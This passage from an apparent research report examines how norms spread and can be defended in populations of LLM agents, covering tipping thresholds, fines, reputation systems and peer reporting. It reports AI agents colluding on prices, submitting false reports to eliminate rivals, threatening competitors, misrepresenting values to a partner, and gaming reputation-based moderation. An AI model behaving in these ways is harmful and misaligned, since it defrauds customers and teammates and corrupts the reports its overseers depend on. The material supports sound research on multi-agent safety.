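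They started all the ordinary agents with full records of one word, committed a fraction of the population to the other word, and ran the simulation 200 times. If the population switched words in at least half the runs, they tried a smaller committed fraction, and otherwise a larger one. They repeated this until they knew the critical fraction to within one percentage point.

On the most uneven network, agents had between 4 and 100 partners, with an average of 8.6. The median critical fraction was 3% when the committed agents sat at the best-connected positions (the hubs), 16% when they sat at random positions, and 35% when they sat at the least connected ones. On a network with fewer large hubs, the medians were 6%, 13% and 15%, respectively.

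Differences in how many partners agents have explain most of this. The best-connected 2.5% of agents on the uneven network have about 55 partners each, compared with an average of 8.6, so they hold 2.5% × 55/8.6, or about 16%, of all the ends of links. If every link is equally likely to be used, a committed group at the hubs takes part in as large a share of the meetings as a randomly placed group six times its size. The least connected 35% of agents also account for roughly the same share. The committed agents' share of interactions seems to be what matters. De Marzo and colleagues similarly argue that, when forming opinions, agents respond to the majority they are shown, so a minority can tip a population without reaching the critical number if it posts more than its share or a ranking algorithm promotes it.

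The model and the direction of the change matter at least as much as the network. In the table below, the favored word is the one that wins when no convention exists yet, and the committed agents are placed at random. Each figure is the median across the word pairs.

| Model | Overturning the favored word: four partners each | Overturning the favored word: everyone meets everyone | Overturning the other word: four partners each | Overturning the other word: everyone meets everyone |
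|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 17% | 5% | 10% |
| Phi-4 | 13% | 29% | 10% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | 42% | 44% | 7% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 24% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, tests in which every agent interacts with every other overestimate how well a convention would resist a minority on a sparse network. For Llama's favored words, the same tests underestimate it, so no single correction works in every case.

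The share of committed agents needed also varies widely around the medians. When QwQ-32B agents chose between "young" and "old" in a population where any agent could meet any other, overturning one word required 99% of the agents to be committed, while overturning the other required 0.3%. With Llama, some conventions collapsed without any committed agents. A committed group could presumably keep a population on such an unstable convention only while the group remained.

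### One mechanism for seeding and for planting

In these models, a committed minority can spread a bad norm or a good one. If an operator can make disclosing conflicts of interest a habit by adding a few agents that always do it, a competitor can add a few that never do. But the two sides need different numbers of agents. In the worked example, 15 agents could pull the population away from its leaning and 6 could bring it back. The advantage therefore goes to whichever side, operator or attacker, favors the norm the model already leans toward. Training determines much of that leaning, but developers can't train for every norm that agents will someday need.

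Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, tested whether cooperative agents could steer their teams toward cooperation in a social dilemma. Two teams of five agents played ten rounds. In each round, the members of a team discussed whether to cooperate with the other team, then voted. If both teams cooperated, each gained 3 points, and if both defected, each lost 3. If only one defected, it gained 6 and the other lost 6. Teams of unmodified Qwen3-14B agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. When the experimenters replaced one member with a copy fine-tuned on cooperative arguments written by a larger model, Kimi-K2, the rate rose to 62.2%. Adding more such members raised the rate further, to as much as 95.6%.

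The trained agent is one of five voters, so its own vote accounts for some of the increase. In a second test, it could announce its vote but not argue for it, and cooperation reached only 38%. Most of the gain therefore came from its arguments, whereas the change in the naming game depended on the size of the minority. The same kind of fine-tuning could presumably also produce an agent that argues persuasively for defection.

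It is less clear whether the cooperation would last. When Hsing and colleagues replaced the trained agents with ordinary ones after cooperation had become stable, the teams only partly kept the norm. The agents had little memory to sustain it, because the program deleted each round's discussion and left them only the outcome of the previous round.

### What raises the threshold

An operator who wants a convention to withstand pressure can raise the leaning h or lower the conformity β in the formula. The leaning grows if the developer trains for the norm or the deployer states it in the prompt. Conformity falls if agents reason before they answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven peers all giving the same wrong answer. The models switched from their own answer to the peers' in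 13.3% of cases when they answered at once and in 6.7% when they reasoned first.

Reducing the influence of any one agent should also help, since attacking from a hub takes the least effort. A platform could cap how often one agent appears in others' feeds, or show each agent's position only once, however often it posts. Checking who occupies the hubs takes less work than checking every agent.

Another option is to keep committed agents on the right side permanently. In the example with h = 0.1, keeping the six agents that could bring the population back would make the wrong state unstable. An attacker could still push the population into that state, but it would recover once the attacker left. *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* (2026), a mathematical study of simpler agents, derives a condition under which competing bots cancel one another exactly and a criterion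 for where to place the counter-bots. These results apply to the study's own equations, and exact cancellation should not be expected among language models.

Longer memory slows a takeover, but it may not prevent one. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) models simple rule-following agents that adopt whatever most of their neighbors have done recently, along with committed agents that can move around the network. Memory slowed change in this model, but in many configurations the committed minority always won eventually. The ordinary agents have no preference of their own to return to, which makes them easier to convert than most language models.

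Group labels are a risky defense. When Soffer and colleagues told a model that it belonged to "Group Blue" and that the seven wrong peers belonged to "Group Green", it followed them in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 16.4% when the peers were also labeled blue. An operator could use this to make agents wary of outsiders, but an attacker would only need to claim membership. Adding a dissenter also didn't help the way it does with people. Across the different kinds of label, one correct peer from the other group made models follow their own group's wrong majority more often, 21.4% of the time compared with 16.7%.

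A more drastic measure is to store the agent's opinion outside the language model. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, kept each agent's belief as a probability in ordinary code. One model call turned the belief into speech, another rated what the agent heard, and a fixed rule moved the belief part of the way toward that rating. In groups of 20 agents running on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Llama 4 Scout or Claude Sonnet 4.6, committed minorities of 5% to 40% shifted the majority smoothly, with no tipping point. The rule also draws each agent back toward its initial opinion, so the majority should return when the minority leaves. The drawback is that even a 5% minority has some influence, whereas in a system with a tipping point, a minority below it has almost none.

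All of these measures, except perhaps the last, protect whichever norm is in place. If an operator makes a population hard to tip and later finds that it has settled on a harmful norm, they face the same high threshold an attacker would have faced. They then have to change the agents' prompts or model, or replace the agents.

### From opinion games to real tasks

Most of the numbers above come from choices between two words or two slogans, where no answer is correct. A population can keep its answer in such a game only because an agent that faces a unanimous majority almost always joins it. In the conformity model with β = 2 and h = 0.1, it does so 97% of the time. In the experiments by Soffer and colleagues, where the questions had a correct answer, models joined the majority 13.3% of the time on average, and only one of the 12 models, Llama 3.2 3B, exceeded 17%. At that rate, a population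 that was unanimously wrong would mostly correct itself at the next update. But the average can include hard questions on which models give in far more often. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models changed their answers more readily when they were less confident and when the majority was larger. So the conformity model probably applies best to matters of taste, policy and custom, and to factual questions near the limit of what a model knows.

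Beliefs that come in degrees may behave differently. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models, from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, revised the probability they gave a claim after receiving a peer's estimate. Dhayalkar then used the measured responses to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. Making 10% of the agents immovable shifted the average belief by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it prevented consensus. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100% to zero.

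This is evidence against easy takeovers, but it is weaker than it looks. Ten percent is below many of the thresholds in the naming game, and an agent that hears one neighbor per round would meet only about three immovable agents in 30 rounds. Some of the lost consensus may also result from how consensus is measured. A run counts as consensus if the standard deviation of beliefs is below 0.12, but if 10% of agents sit at 0.95 and the rest agree perfectly on 0.5, the standard deviation is already 0.135. Dhayalkar also found that the network's connectivity explained practically none of the variation in the final average. That fits Passaro and colleagues' finding that the network seldom changes which word wins, but it doesn't show what a minority at the hubs can do.

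Real tasks usually offer more than two options. Passaro and colleagues note that a larger set opens indirect routes from one convention to another, which changes how much effort an attack takes. Real populations also often mix models, and Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) report in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* that a model's susceptibility to peer influence can change when its peers are a different model.

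Agents at work seem to take cues from one another. In simulated workflows, *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found that agents that could see their peers' messages began to volunteer help outside their assigned tasks. During the cyberattack on Hugging Face in July 2026, an OpenAI agent gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Neither case establishes a critical mass, because nobody varied the number of peers.

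An operator can do that for its own task with little effort. The operator gives one agent the real prompt and a made-up list of what the other agents have done, such as whether each skipped a review step or carried it out. Repeating this with different proportions of the two actions gives the agent's P(m), and fitting β and h to it shows whether a bad habit could persist once it had spread. If the agents keep records of their own past actions, the test has to include those records too, because the formula describes agents without them.

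## Incentives: changing what a norm pays

In the naming games, agents got the same reward for matching whichever name they used, so only expectations and the models' own leanings could determine which convention they adopted. Conventions at work often bring different rewards, and the most rewarding one may be harmful. Suppose that agents in a software company pass work to one another in random pairs. Under convention A, which is safe, they attach test results to each piece of work. Under convention B, which is unsafe, they skip the tests and finish sooner. If both agents in a pair follow A, each gets a reward of 2, and if both follow B, each gets 3. If they follow different conventions, the handover fails and neither gets a reward.

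If a share p of agents follows A, an agent that meets a random partner earns an average of 2p by following A and 3(1 − p) by following B. A is the better choice when 2p > 3(1 − p), that is, when more than 60% of agents follow it.

Now the company fines every use of B by 1, whether or not the partner also uses B. B then earns 3(1 − p) − 1, or 2 − 3p, and A is better once more than 40% of agents follow it. Both conventions give each agent 2 when everyone follows them, but A has the lower threshold because a mismatch leaves the agent using B with −1 and the agent using A with 0.

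| Share that follows A | A earns | B earns without the fine | B earns with the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 2.85 | 1.85 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 2.10 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 1.60 | 0.60 | −0.40 |

If agents are evenly split between the two conventions, the fine makes A pay more than B. But if 95% of them use B, an agent that switched to A on its own would still cut its earnings from 1.85 to 0.10, so the agents keep skipping the tests and pay the fine.

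A larger fine would move them to A. With a fine of F, A is better when p > (3 − F)/5. If 5% already follow A, the fine has to exceed 2.75, and a fine above 3 makes A better whatever the others do. A fine of 1 can also work if something else shifts the agents' expectations. For example, agents committed to A would have to make up more than 60% of the population to overturn B without the fine, but only a little over 40% with it. Once nearly everyone uses A, the company can drop the fine, since A sustains itself above 60%. If the company drops the fine at 50%, the population goes back to B.

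If the company catches only one in four uses of B, the fine has to be four times as large to have the same average effect.

### Paying to cooperate

Convention A needs no fine once it is established, but cooperation in a social dilemma still needs one, or something equivalent, because agents remain tempted to defect.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), an early test with language models, introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents, all running on the same model, draw on a shared resource that regrows, such as the fish in a lake. An agent that takes more keeps the whole gain, while all five share the loss of future stock. Only the largest and most powerful models of the time ever sustained the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. Success depended heavily on communication between the agents.

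Changing the prompt also helped. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording, which warns that if everyone takes more than the sustainable amount, "the shared resources will decrease next month". This warning explains the payoffs without changing them, so some of the early collapses probably came from poor foresight rather than greed.

GovSim's agents couldn't spend anything to discipline one another. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, added that option. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, which ran as follows:

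1. Each agent joins either a group with sanctions or a group without them.
2. It receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its group's pot. The program multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's members.
3. In the group with sanctions, each agent has another 20 tokens to keep or spend on the others. A token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1, and a token spent on a punishment takes 3 away.

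If all seven agents are in one group, an agent gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, for each token it contributes, so it gains about 15.4 by keeping all 20. If each of the other six spent one token on punishing it, it would lose 18, so one token each is enough to deter it. But each of the six would rather leave the punishing to the other five, so enforcing the norm is also a social dilemma.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
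|---|---|---|---|
| People, in a 2006 experiment | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
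| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The models trained to reason at length before answering (the o1 and o3 families) contributed less than the others. In its stated reasoning, o1-mini worked out that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high reasoning come from one run each, and the other figures come from five runs each.

People relied mostly on punishment, while every model preferred rewards. Rewards are a weaker deterrent because it takes three reward tokens to change a payoff as much as one punishment token. Rewards also use up tokens every round, whereas a credible threat of punishment uses none while everyone complies. GPT-4o agents contributed two thirds of their tokens without punishing anyone, so fear of punishment can hardly explain their cooperation. They may simply have learned to cooperate in training, and it isn't clear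 how long they would keep cooperating if someone persistently free-rode.

Punishment can also cost more than it brings in. The o3-mini agents at high reasoning earned an average of 37 tokens a round, but would have earned 40 if nobody had contributed or punished.

### What works on newer models

Newer models cooperate less, at least when the prompt tells them to pursue their own score. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o on four social dilemmas. In one-off games, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time, including those that didn't reason first. This makes reasoning a less convincing explanation for the earlier result. The instructions also differed, since Guzman Piedrahita's prompts set no goal and *CoopEval*'s told each agent to maximize its own points.

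The team then changed the games to make cooperation worthwhile. In the table, 0% means the agents earned what they would if everyone defected, and 100% means they earned what they would if everyone cooperated. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

| Change to the game | Mixed population | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
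| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partner each round, whose record is visible | 32% | not tested |
| A mediator that agents can let choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| A contract with payments between agents | 80% | 100% |

Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can make cooperation more rewarding than defection. In this version, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one agent defects, it gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a game lasts five rounds on average. Against a partner that cooperates until the other agent defects and then always defects, an agent earns an average of 5 × 2 = 10 by always cooperating and 3 + 4 × 1 = 7 by always defecting.

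A contract can work even if the agents never meet again. If a defector has to pay 2 to any cooperator it meets, defecting on a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the partner does. The payment works like a fine, except that the money stays in the population.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation is possible under repeated play, the mediator and the contract, but universal defection also remains an equilibrium, as universal use of B did under the small fine. Contracts may have done best partly because the agents proposed and voted on them before playing, and so knew what to expect of one another.

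### Voting on a norm

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) looks at voting more directly, in a fishing game where agents aren't told the payoff formula. Agents play villagers who must eat a fixed amount of fish each day. In every round, they choose how hard to fish and may punish another villager. They then see what the others did and earned, and propose and vote on a policy for the whole village. A run ends when the fish stock collapses, a villager starves, or 50 rounds have passed.

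The lake holds at most 300 fish, and the stock regrows fastest when the lake is half full. In the rich setting, where the growth rate is 0.6, it then grows by 0.6 × 150 × ½ = 45 fish a round, or 4.5 for each of the ten villagers. In the harsh setting, the growth rate is 0.2 and each villager's sustainable share is only 1.5 fish. A good norm has to let villagers take enough to live on without overfishing. Some populations that began with altruistic instructions took too little and starved even though the lake was full of fish.

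The team tested which parts of the design mattered by removing them, using DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. Villages that could neither vote nor learn from their neighbors' results lasted 16 rounds on average. Those that could only learn from neighbors lasted 18, and those that could only vote lasted 27. Villages that began with selfish instructions lasted 38 rounds with voting alone. They sometimes did worse when they could also learn from neighbors, perhaps because the villager with the most fish is often the one overfishing.

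Voting helped DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen far more than GPT-4o, whose villages lasted under 17 rounds with voting. The policy texts from the rich setting suggest one reason is that DeepSeek-R1 villagers cut their fishing sooner. They started at full effort and had voted to reduce it to 0.6 by round 10, which GPT-4o villagers didn't do until round 30. So a reasoning model did best here, although reasoning models did worst in the public goods game. This may be because careful thought leads an agent to free-ride in the public goods game, while in the lake simulation the agent also has to work out how much everyone can fish and still survive.

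It is unclear how much punishment contributed. Cooperation collapsed when the team switched punishment off in a version with simple rule-following agents, but in the tests with language models, they removed only voting and learning.

### Reputation as an incentive

When agents have reputations, how an agent acts now affects how others treat it later. Suppose that helping another agent lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5. An agent that refuses to help keeps 1, but if there is more than a one in five chance that its refusal makes a later partner withhold help, it loses more than it gains on average. Reputation encourages helping only if agents penalize the reputations of free-riders without also penalizing those who refuse to help free-riders.

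Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, asked 21 models to rate people who had helped or refused to help someone, using 43,200 short descriptions. Nearly all the models agreed that helping a person in good standing is good and refusing is bad, but they disagreed about how to treat a person in bad standing. There are four consistent answers, and the team simulated each with 100 simple agents that copy whichever strategy earns more.

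| Judging rule | Helping someone in bad standing | Refusing someone in bad standing | Cooperation when reputations are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | about 96% |
| Simple standing | good | good | about 75% |
| Image score | good | bad | about 51% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | about 24% |

Under stern judging, an agent keeps its good reputation by helping everyone who deserves it and no one else. An agent that refuses to help a free-rider damages its own reputation under image score. Shunning is worse, because anyone who meets an agent in bad standing also gets a bad reputation, so bad reputations spread.

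These figures apply when everyone shares one opinion of each agent, as on a platform that publishes scores. When each agent keeps its own opinions, the order changes. If one observer thinks well of a recipient and another doesn't, under stern judging they will disagree about whoever helps the recipient, then about whoever helps that helper, and so on. Under image score they both approve of the helper, since the recipient's standing doesn't matter. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model close to stern judging, produced the most cooperation with public reputations and almost none with private ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, close to image score, produced a moderate amount in both cases. Most models fell between image score and simple standing, and newer versions tended to be closer to simple standing.

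Pires and colleagues also tested four additions to the prompt. Telling a model that its ratings influence others and that its goal is to maximize cooperation moved every model tested toward image score. Asking a model to consider whether its ratings discouraged refusals made it harsher on those who refuse. Asking it to put itself in the helper's place, or to imagine everyone using its rule, affected models differently. Imagining everyone using its rule led Llama 3.1 8B to rate everyone as bad. On a platform with public scores, if the model already leans toward simple standing, an instruction to maximize cooperation could shift it to a rule that supports less cooperation.

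The simulated agents in that study act on reputations by design, but real models may not. When partners changed every round in the CoopEval games, agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Also showing them the records of their partner's past partners lowered the score from 32% to 23%. An operator who publishes reputation scores should therefore check that agents who behave well are treated better.

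### When the incentive protects a harmful norm

Sellers that keep prices high are cooperating with one another at their customers' expense. Together they earn the most when all of them charge a high price, but each gains for a while by undercutting the rest. The prospect of a price war can deter undercutting, just as the prospect of losing cooperation deters defection in a repeated dilemma.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and they were told to pursue long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Prices settled above the competitive level, which is the level where neither seller could gain by changing its price alone. In one version of the prompt, the agents were told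 again that profit came first. In the other, they were told that a lower price usually sells more. With the first version, profits came close to a monopoly's.

The agents kept prices high partly to avoid retaliation. They answered a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods. When the experimenters rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set higher prices. A later version of the paper, from August 2026, reports that the main findings hold for GPT-5.2.

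If the threat of retaliation supports high prices, anything that weakens the threat should lower them. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents running on DeepSeek-R1. Two agents told to value long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one agent valued only short-run profit, and to 7% when one had less data on past prices. The markup rose to 36% with three sellers, then fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a large model with a smaller one left the markup almost unchanged, at 21%, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) likewise found that prices depended on how sellers deployed their agents as well as on the model and prompt, so an auditor who reads only the prompt can miss the problem.

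Regulators can also change the payoffs. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed that agents choosing how much of several products to make divided the market between them. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) repeated that experiment under three regimes, with 90 runs of each. Without rules, half the runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the prompt brought no reliable improvement. When software monitored the market and imposed published penalties, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did respond to a prompt against collusion, but a ban without penalties leaves the incentive to collude in place.

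Prices are only one example. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, ran small simulations of several kinds of work in which agents' interests partly conflict:

- **Pricing.** Three sellers with the same costs could post a price and a message in each of ten rounds. Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none of five when the prompt favored long-term returns, and in three of five when the agents also had a patient, reward-seeking persona.
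- **Queueing.** Three agents needed ten hours each on a shared processor, with only 20 cheap hours available. An agent that had finished a stage could move another to the front of the queue. In four of six trials the first agent moved the third ahead of the second, and the third often returned the favor. When this was free, the two of them tended to use up the cheap hours and the second agent couldn't finish.
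- **Dull tasks.** Three agents had to divide three tasks among themselves, and the project failed if any task was left over. When two of the tasks paid very little for the time they took, the project failed in all three runs, although the agents knew the rule.
- **Reporting.** One agent held the only map and passed on the values of locations to a partner. It was to put the team's score first and its own second. Of its 128 reports, 72 were false, and in the case the team describes in detail, the agent kept better locations for itself.

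These samples are small, and the pricing results in particular could easily have come out differently. But in the queueing game, a payoff did undo a bad norm. When moving another agent forward cost $80, the alliance lasted only one exchange, because a second favor cost money and brought no benefit. Warnings in the prompt were often not enough in these simulations. Competition for an audience, as among the marketing agents described earlier, can similarly reward deception.

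### Whether language models follow payoffs

Every threshold in this section depends on the assumption that agents choose the action with the highest payoff, but language models often don't. For example, the Llama 3.1 agents in the naming game dropped a winning name. In the CoopEval games, GPT-4o sometimes identified the best action and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". In the pricing experiment, a few words in the prompt changed prices even though the payoffs stayed the same.

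In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) measured how closely newer models follow a payoff threshold. An agent can answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35, or give up that reward and incur a cost k to uncover a hazard that threatens its partner. If it uncovers the hazard, the team succeeds and the agent receives a share α of the value. Uncovering the hazard therefore earns the agent more only when α is above 0.35 + k. If k is 0.10, for example, α must exceed 0.45.

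Some models switched between checking and not checking almost exactly where the formula predicts. Across nine costs, GPT-5.6 Sol's switching point was off by 0.013 on average, Nemotron-3 Ultra's by 0.024 and Claude Opus 4.8's by 0.030. Nemotron checked in none of 405 decisions when checking earned slightly less than not checking, and in 404 of 405 when it earned slightly more. But Claude Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of the decisions where checking left it worse off, and Opus in 46.3%. Both could correctly identify which choice earned more, and their written explanations sometimes justified the loss as a way to keep the partner safe.

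That kind of departure is welcome here, but an operator can't count on it. In a fuller version of the game with live partners, Fable 5 checked in 56% of episodes when k was zero and in only 6% when k was 0.15. The same model can be almost indifferent to k in one setting and very sensitive to it in another. The objection limits payoff calculations, but they still show which way a fine or a reward pushes and roughly how large it must be for an agent that responds to it. A fine set just above the calculated threshold leaves no room for error, and finding the actual switching point requires a test with the real model, prompt and task.

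Payoffs can also shape a population whose agents ignore them, because deployers tend to replace agents that earn less. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) examined this in a game where players contribute to avert a shared loss. When the whole population was a single group of players, selection favored the model that contributed least, since it always did better than the others in the group, even when everyone ended up worse off. In populations of at least seven or eight agents, selection favored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite when the risk of loss was moderate or high, and copies of that model playing together achieved the best outcome for the group. When the risk was low, selection favored Qwen3-235B at both population sizes, and the outcome stayed far below the best possible. The winners also changed when selection was weak or when one of the candidate models was missing. A deployer who ranks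 agents only against their immediate teammates may therefore be selecting free-riders.

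## Moderation: reports, verification and reputation

A fine deters agents only if somebody notices the violation. The most thorough check is to have a capable model review everything the agents do, but the amount to review grows with every agent and every act. In the simulated social network that Ye and Steinhardt built, 64 marketing agents can write 960 posts in 15 rounds, and a real platform would run for much longer. The agents already read some of one another's posts as part of their work, so the operator can ask them to report violations, then review only what they report.

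Having agents report violations saves money, but it makes enforcement depend on agents with their own goals. They may report too little because they gain nothing from it, or too much because it harms a rival.

### Who punishes those who do not punish

In the public goods game described earlier, every agent would rather let the others do the punishing. The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in 1986, and Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt his simulation in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. Twenty simple agents each get one opportunity to defect per round. Defecting earns an agent 3 points and takes 1 point from each of the others. Each of the others has the same chance of seeing the defection, and the program draws a new value for that chance each time. Any agent that sees a defection can give up 2 points to take 9 from the defector.

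An agent's boldness is the highest risk of detection at which it still defects, and its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it sees. After every four rounds, the highest scorers get two copies in the next generation, the lowest get none, and both traits occasionally mutate.

A single punishment makes defecting a net loss, since 3 − 9 = −6. But punishing also lowers the punisher's score, and no other agent shares that loss, so agents that never punish tend to outscore those that do. Vengefulness then dies out, boldness spreads and the norm collapses.

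Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm about enforcing norms. An agent that sees a defection and ignores it now risks punishment too. As when a defector is punished, the punisher loses 2 points and the punished agent loses 9. The norm against defecting took hold in all five of Axelrod's runs, which lasted 100 generations each.

Galan and Izquierdo ran the simulation 1,000 times for up to a million generations, and in the long run the norm usually collapsed. Once the norm succeeds, hardly any agent is bold, and the only defections left are those that others are very unlikely to see. An agent that sees one and ignores it is just as unlikely to be caught. Punishing still lowers the punisher's payoff by 2, so vengefulness declines until boldness is advantageous again. The norm collapsed quickly when the metanorm's penalties and the payoff lost by enforcing it were cut to a tenth. Raising the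 gain from defecting from 3 to 10 preserved the norm in almost every run, because more frequent defections gave agents more chances to catch others ignoring them.

An operator could face the same problem after a long period without reports. Either the agents are behaving well or they have stopped reporting, and the operator can't tell which from the number of reports alone.

Language models can carry out a metanorm if their prompts contain one. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, had two groups of four agents split restaurant bills, which tempts each diner to order the expensive meal. Some prompts told the agent to be a "moralist", who scolds both the diners who order it and those who fail to scold them. After each meal, agents could copy the strategy of a more successful diner. The agents followed their assigned strategies,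 and punishment reinforced cooperation, much as an older mathematical model had predicted. The experiment doesn't show that agents would develop a metanorm without instructions.

Agents may also develop the opposite metanorm. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which language-model agents evolved Axelrod's metanorm. But when the prompts made agents very bold and vengeful, in two of ten runs almost all of them cheated and punished anyone who punished cheating. The experimenters attributed this to the other agents judging such punishment disruptive. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) defines metanorms more broadly, as expectations about who will enforce a norm and how, so by that definition a population can have a metanorm against enforcement.

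An operator can make enforcement much less of a burden on agents than it was in Axelrod's simulation. An agent can file a report in one line of text, the operator can describe reporting in the prompt as every agent's responsibility, and the platform carries out the penalty. But when agents compete, an agent benefits from filing a report that removes a rival, even if the report is false.

### Reports as a weapon

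Ye and Steinhardt studied this in three simulated environments. In the marketing environment, described earlier, agents compete for the votes of simulated users. In the chatbot environment, 16 to 64 agents meet in random pairs. Both agents in a pair answer the same request, and the one that wins more votes from five simulated users gets a point. In the fishing environment, a version of the shared-resource game GovSim, 4 to 20 agents fish from a lake that holds up to 3,000 fish. The chatbot rules come from OpenAI's policies and the fishing rules from a United Nations code for fisheries.

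Half the agents in each population were meant to be bad actors, and the experimenters created them in two ways:

- **Fine-tuning.** They trained Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. They trained the good agents on the same amount of good advice and secure code, so the two groups differed only in what the examples taught.
- **Prompting.** One prompt told the agent to win at all costs. Another added a hint that getting rivals removed would help, and a third told it outright to use reports for this. The good agents had a friendly prompt that asked them to report violations they saw.

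The chatbot agents also filed false reports, like the fine-tuned marketing agents described earlier. In both environments, the bad agents' reports were false much more often than the good agents' reports, although the prompts told all the agents to follow the rules. Some of the bad agents wrote down their motives. One marketing agent reported a competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition".

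In the fishing environment, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. A marketing agent gains when any rival is removed, honest or not, while a fishing agent gains most when those who overfish are removed. But the agents prompted to win at all costs filed so many false reports that most of the fishing agents were removed within three rounds.

GPT-OSS-120B agents with the same fine-tuning behaved similarly in all three environments. Doubling the training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples increased false reports, but adding competitors made no clear difference. A few agents also used private messages to threaten rivals or recruit others to report them. Agents have the same incentive wherever their peers' judgments affect their standing, as with votes and complaints on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

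A report counted as false if GPT-5-mini, which judged every agent's conduct after the run, had not flagged the target, so some of the reports counted as false were probably correct. A stronger judge based on GPT-5.4 reached the same verdict on 81% to 89% of agents, but GPT-5-mini had missed 20% to 24% of the violators that the stronger judge found. These errors could explain the gap between good and bad agents only if the bad ones were better at spotting the violations GPT-5-mini missed, which seems unlikely.

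### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt then compared five mechanisms. Reports were voluntary in all of them, and the only penalty was removal.

In the **Naive** version, described earlier, any report removes its target. This requires no checking, but a single false report is enough to eliminate a rival.

**Checked** adds a verifier, a very small model (Qwen3-0.6B) that receives the rules, the target's actions over the last three rounds and the reporter's stated reason. It returns a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the platform removes the target only if the score is 1. This stops many invented accusations. But an agent whose report fails faces no penalty and can try again in the next round, and the platform has to run another check each time.

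Under **Backfire**, the platform removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report. This soon removes agents that file false reports, but it also removes honest agents that make one mistake and agents whose accurate reports the verifier wrongly rejects.

**RepVote** gives every agent a reputation as a reporter, which starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the target. When the score reaches 2/3, the verifier checks the target, and the platform updates the reputations of everyone who contributed and resets the score. A new agent can therefore trigger a check with one report, while an agent with a history of false reports can't. A reporter who makes a mistake loses some influence but stays on the platform. An agent can exploit RepVote by filing easy, accurate reports to make up for false ones, which Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering.

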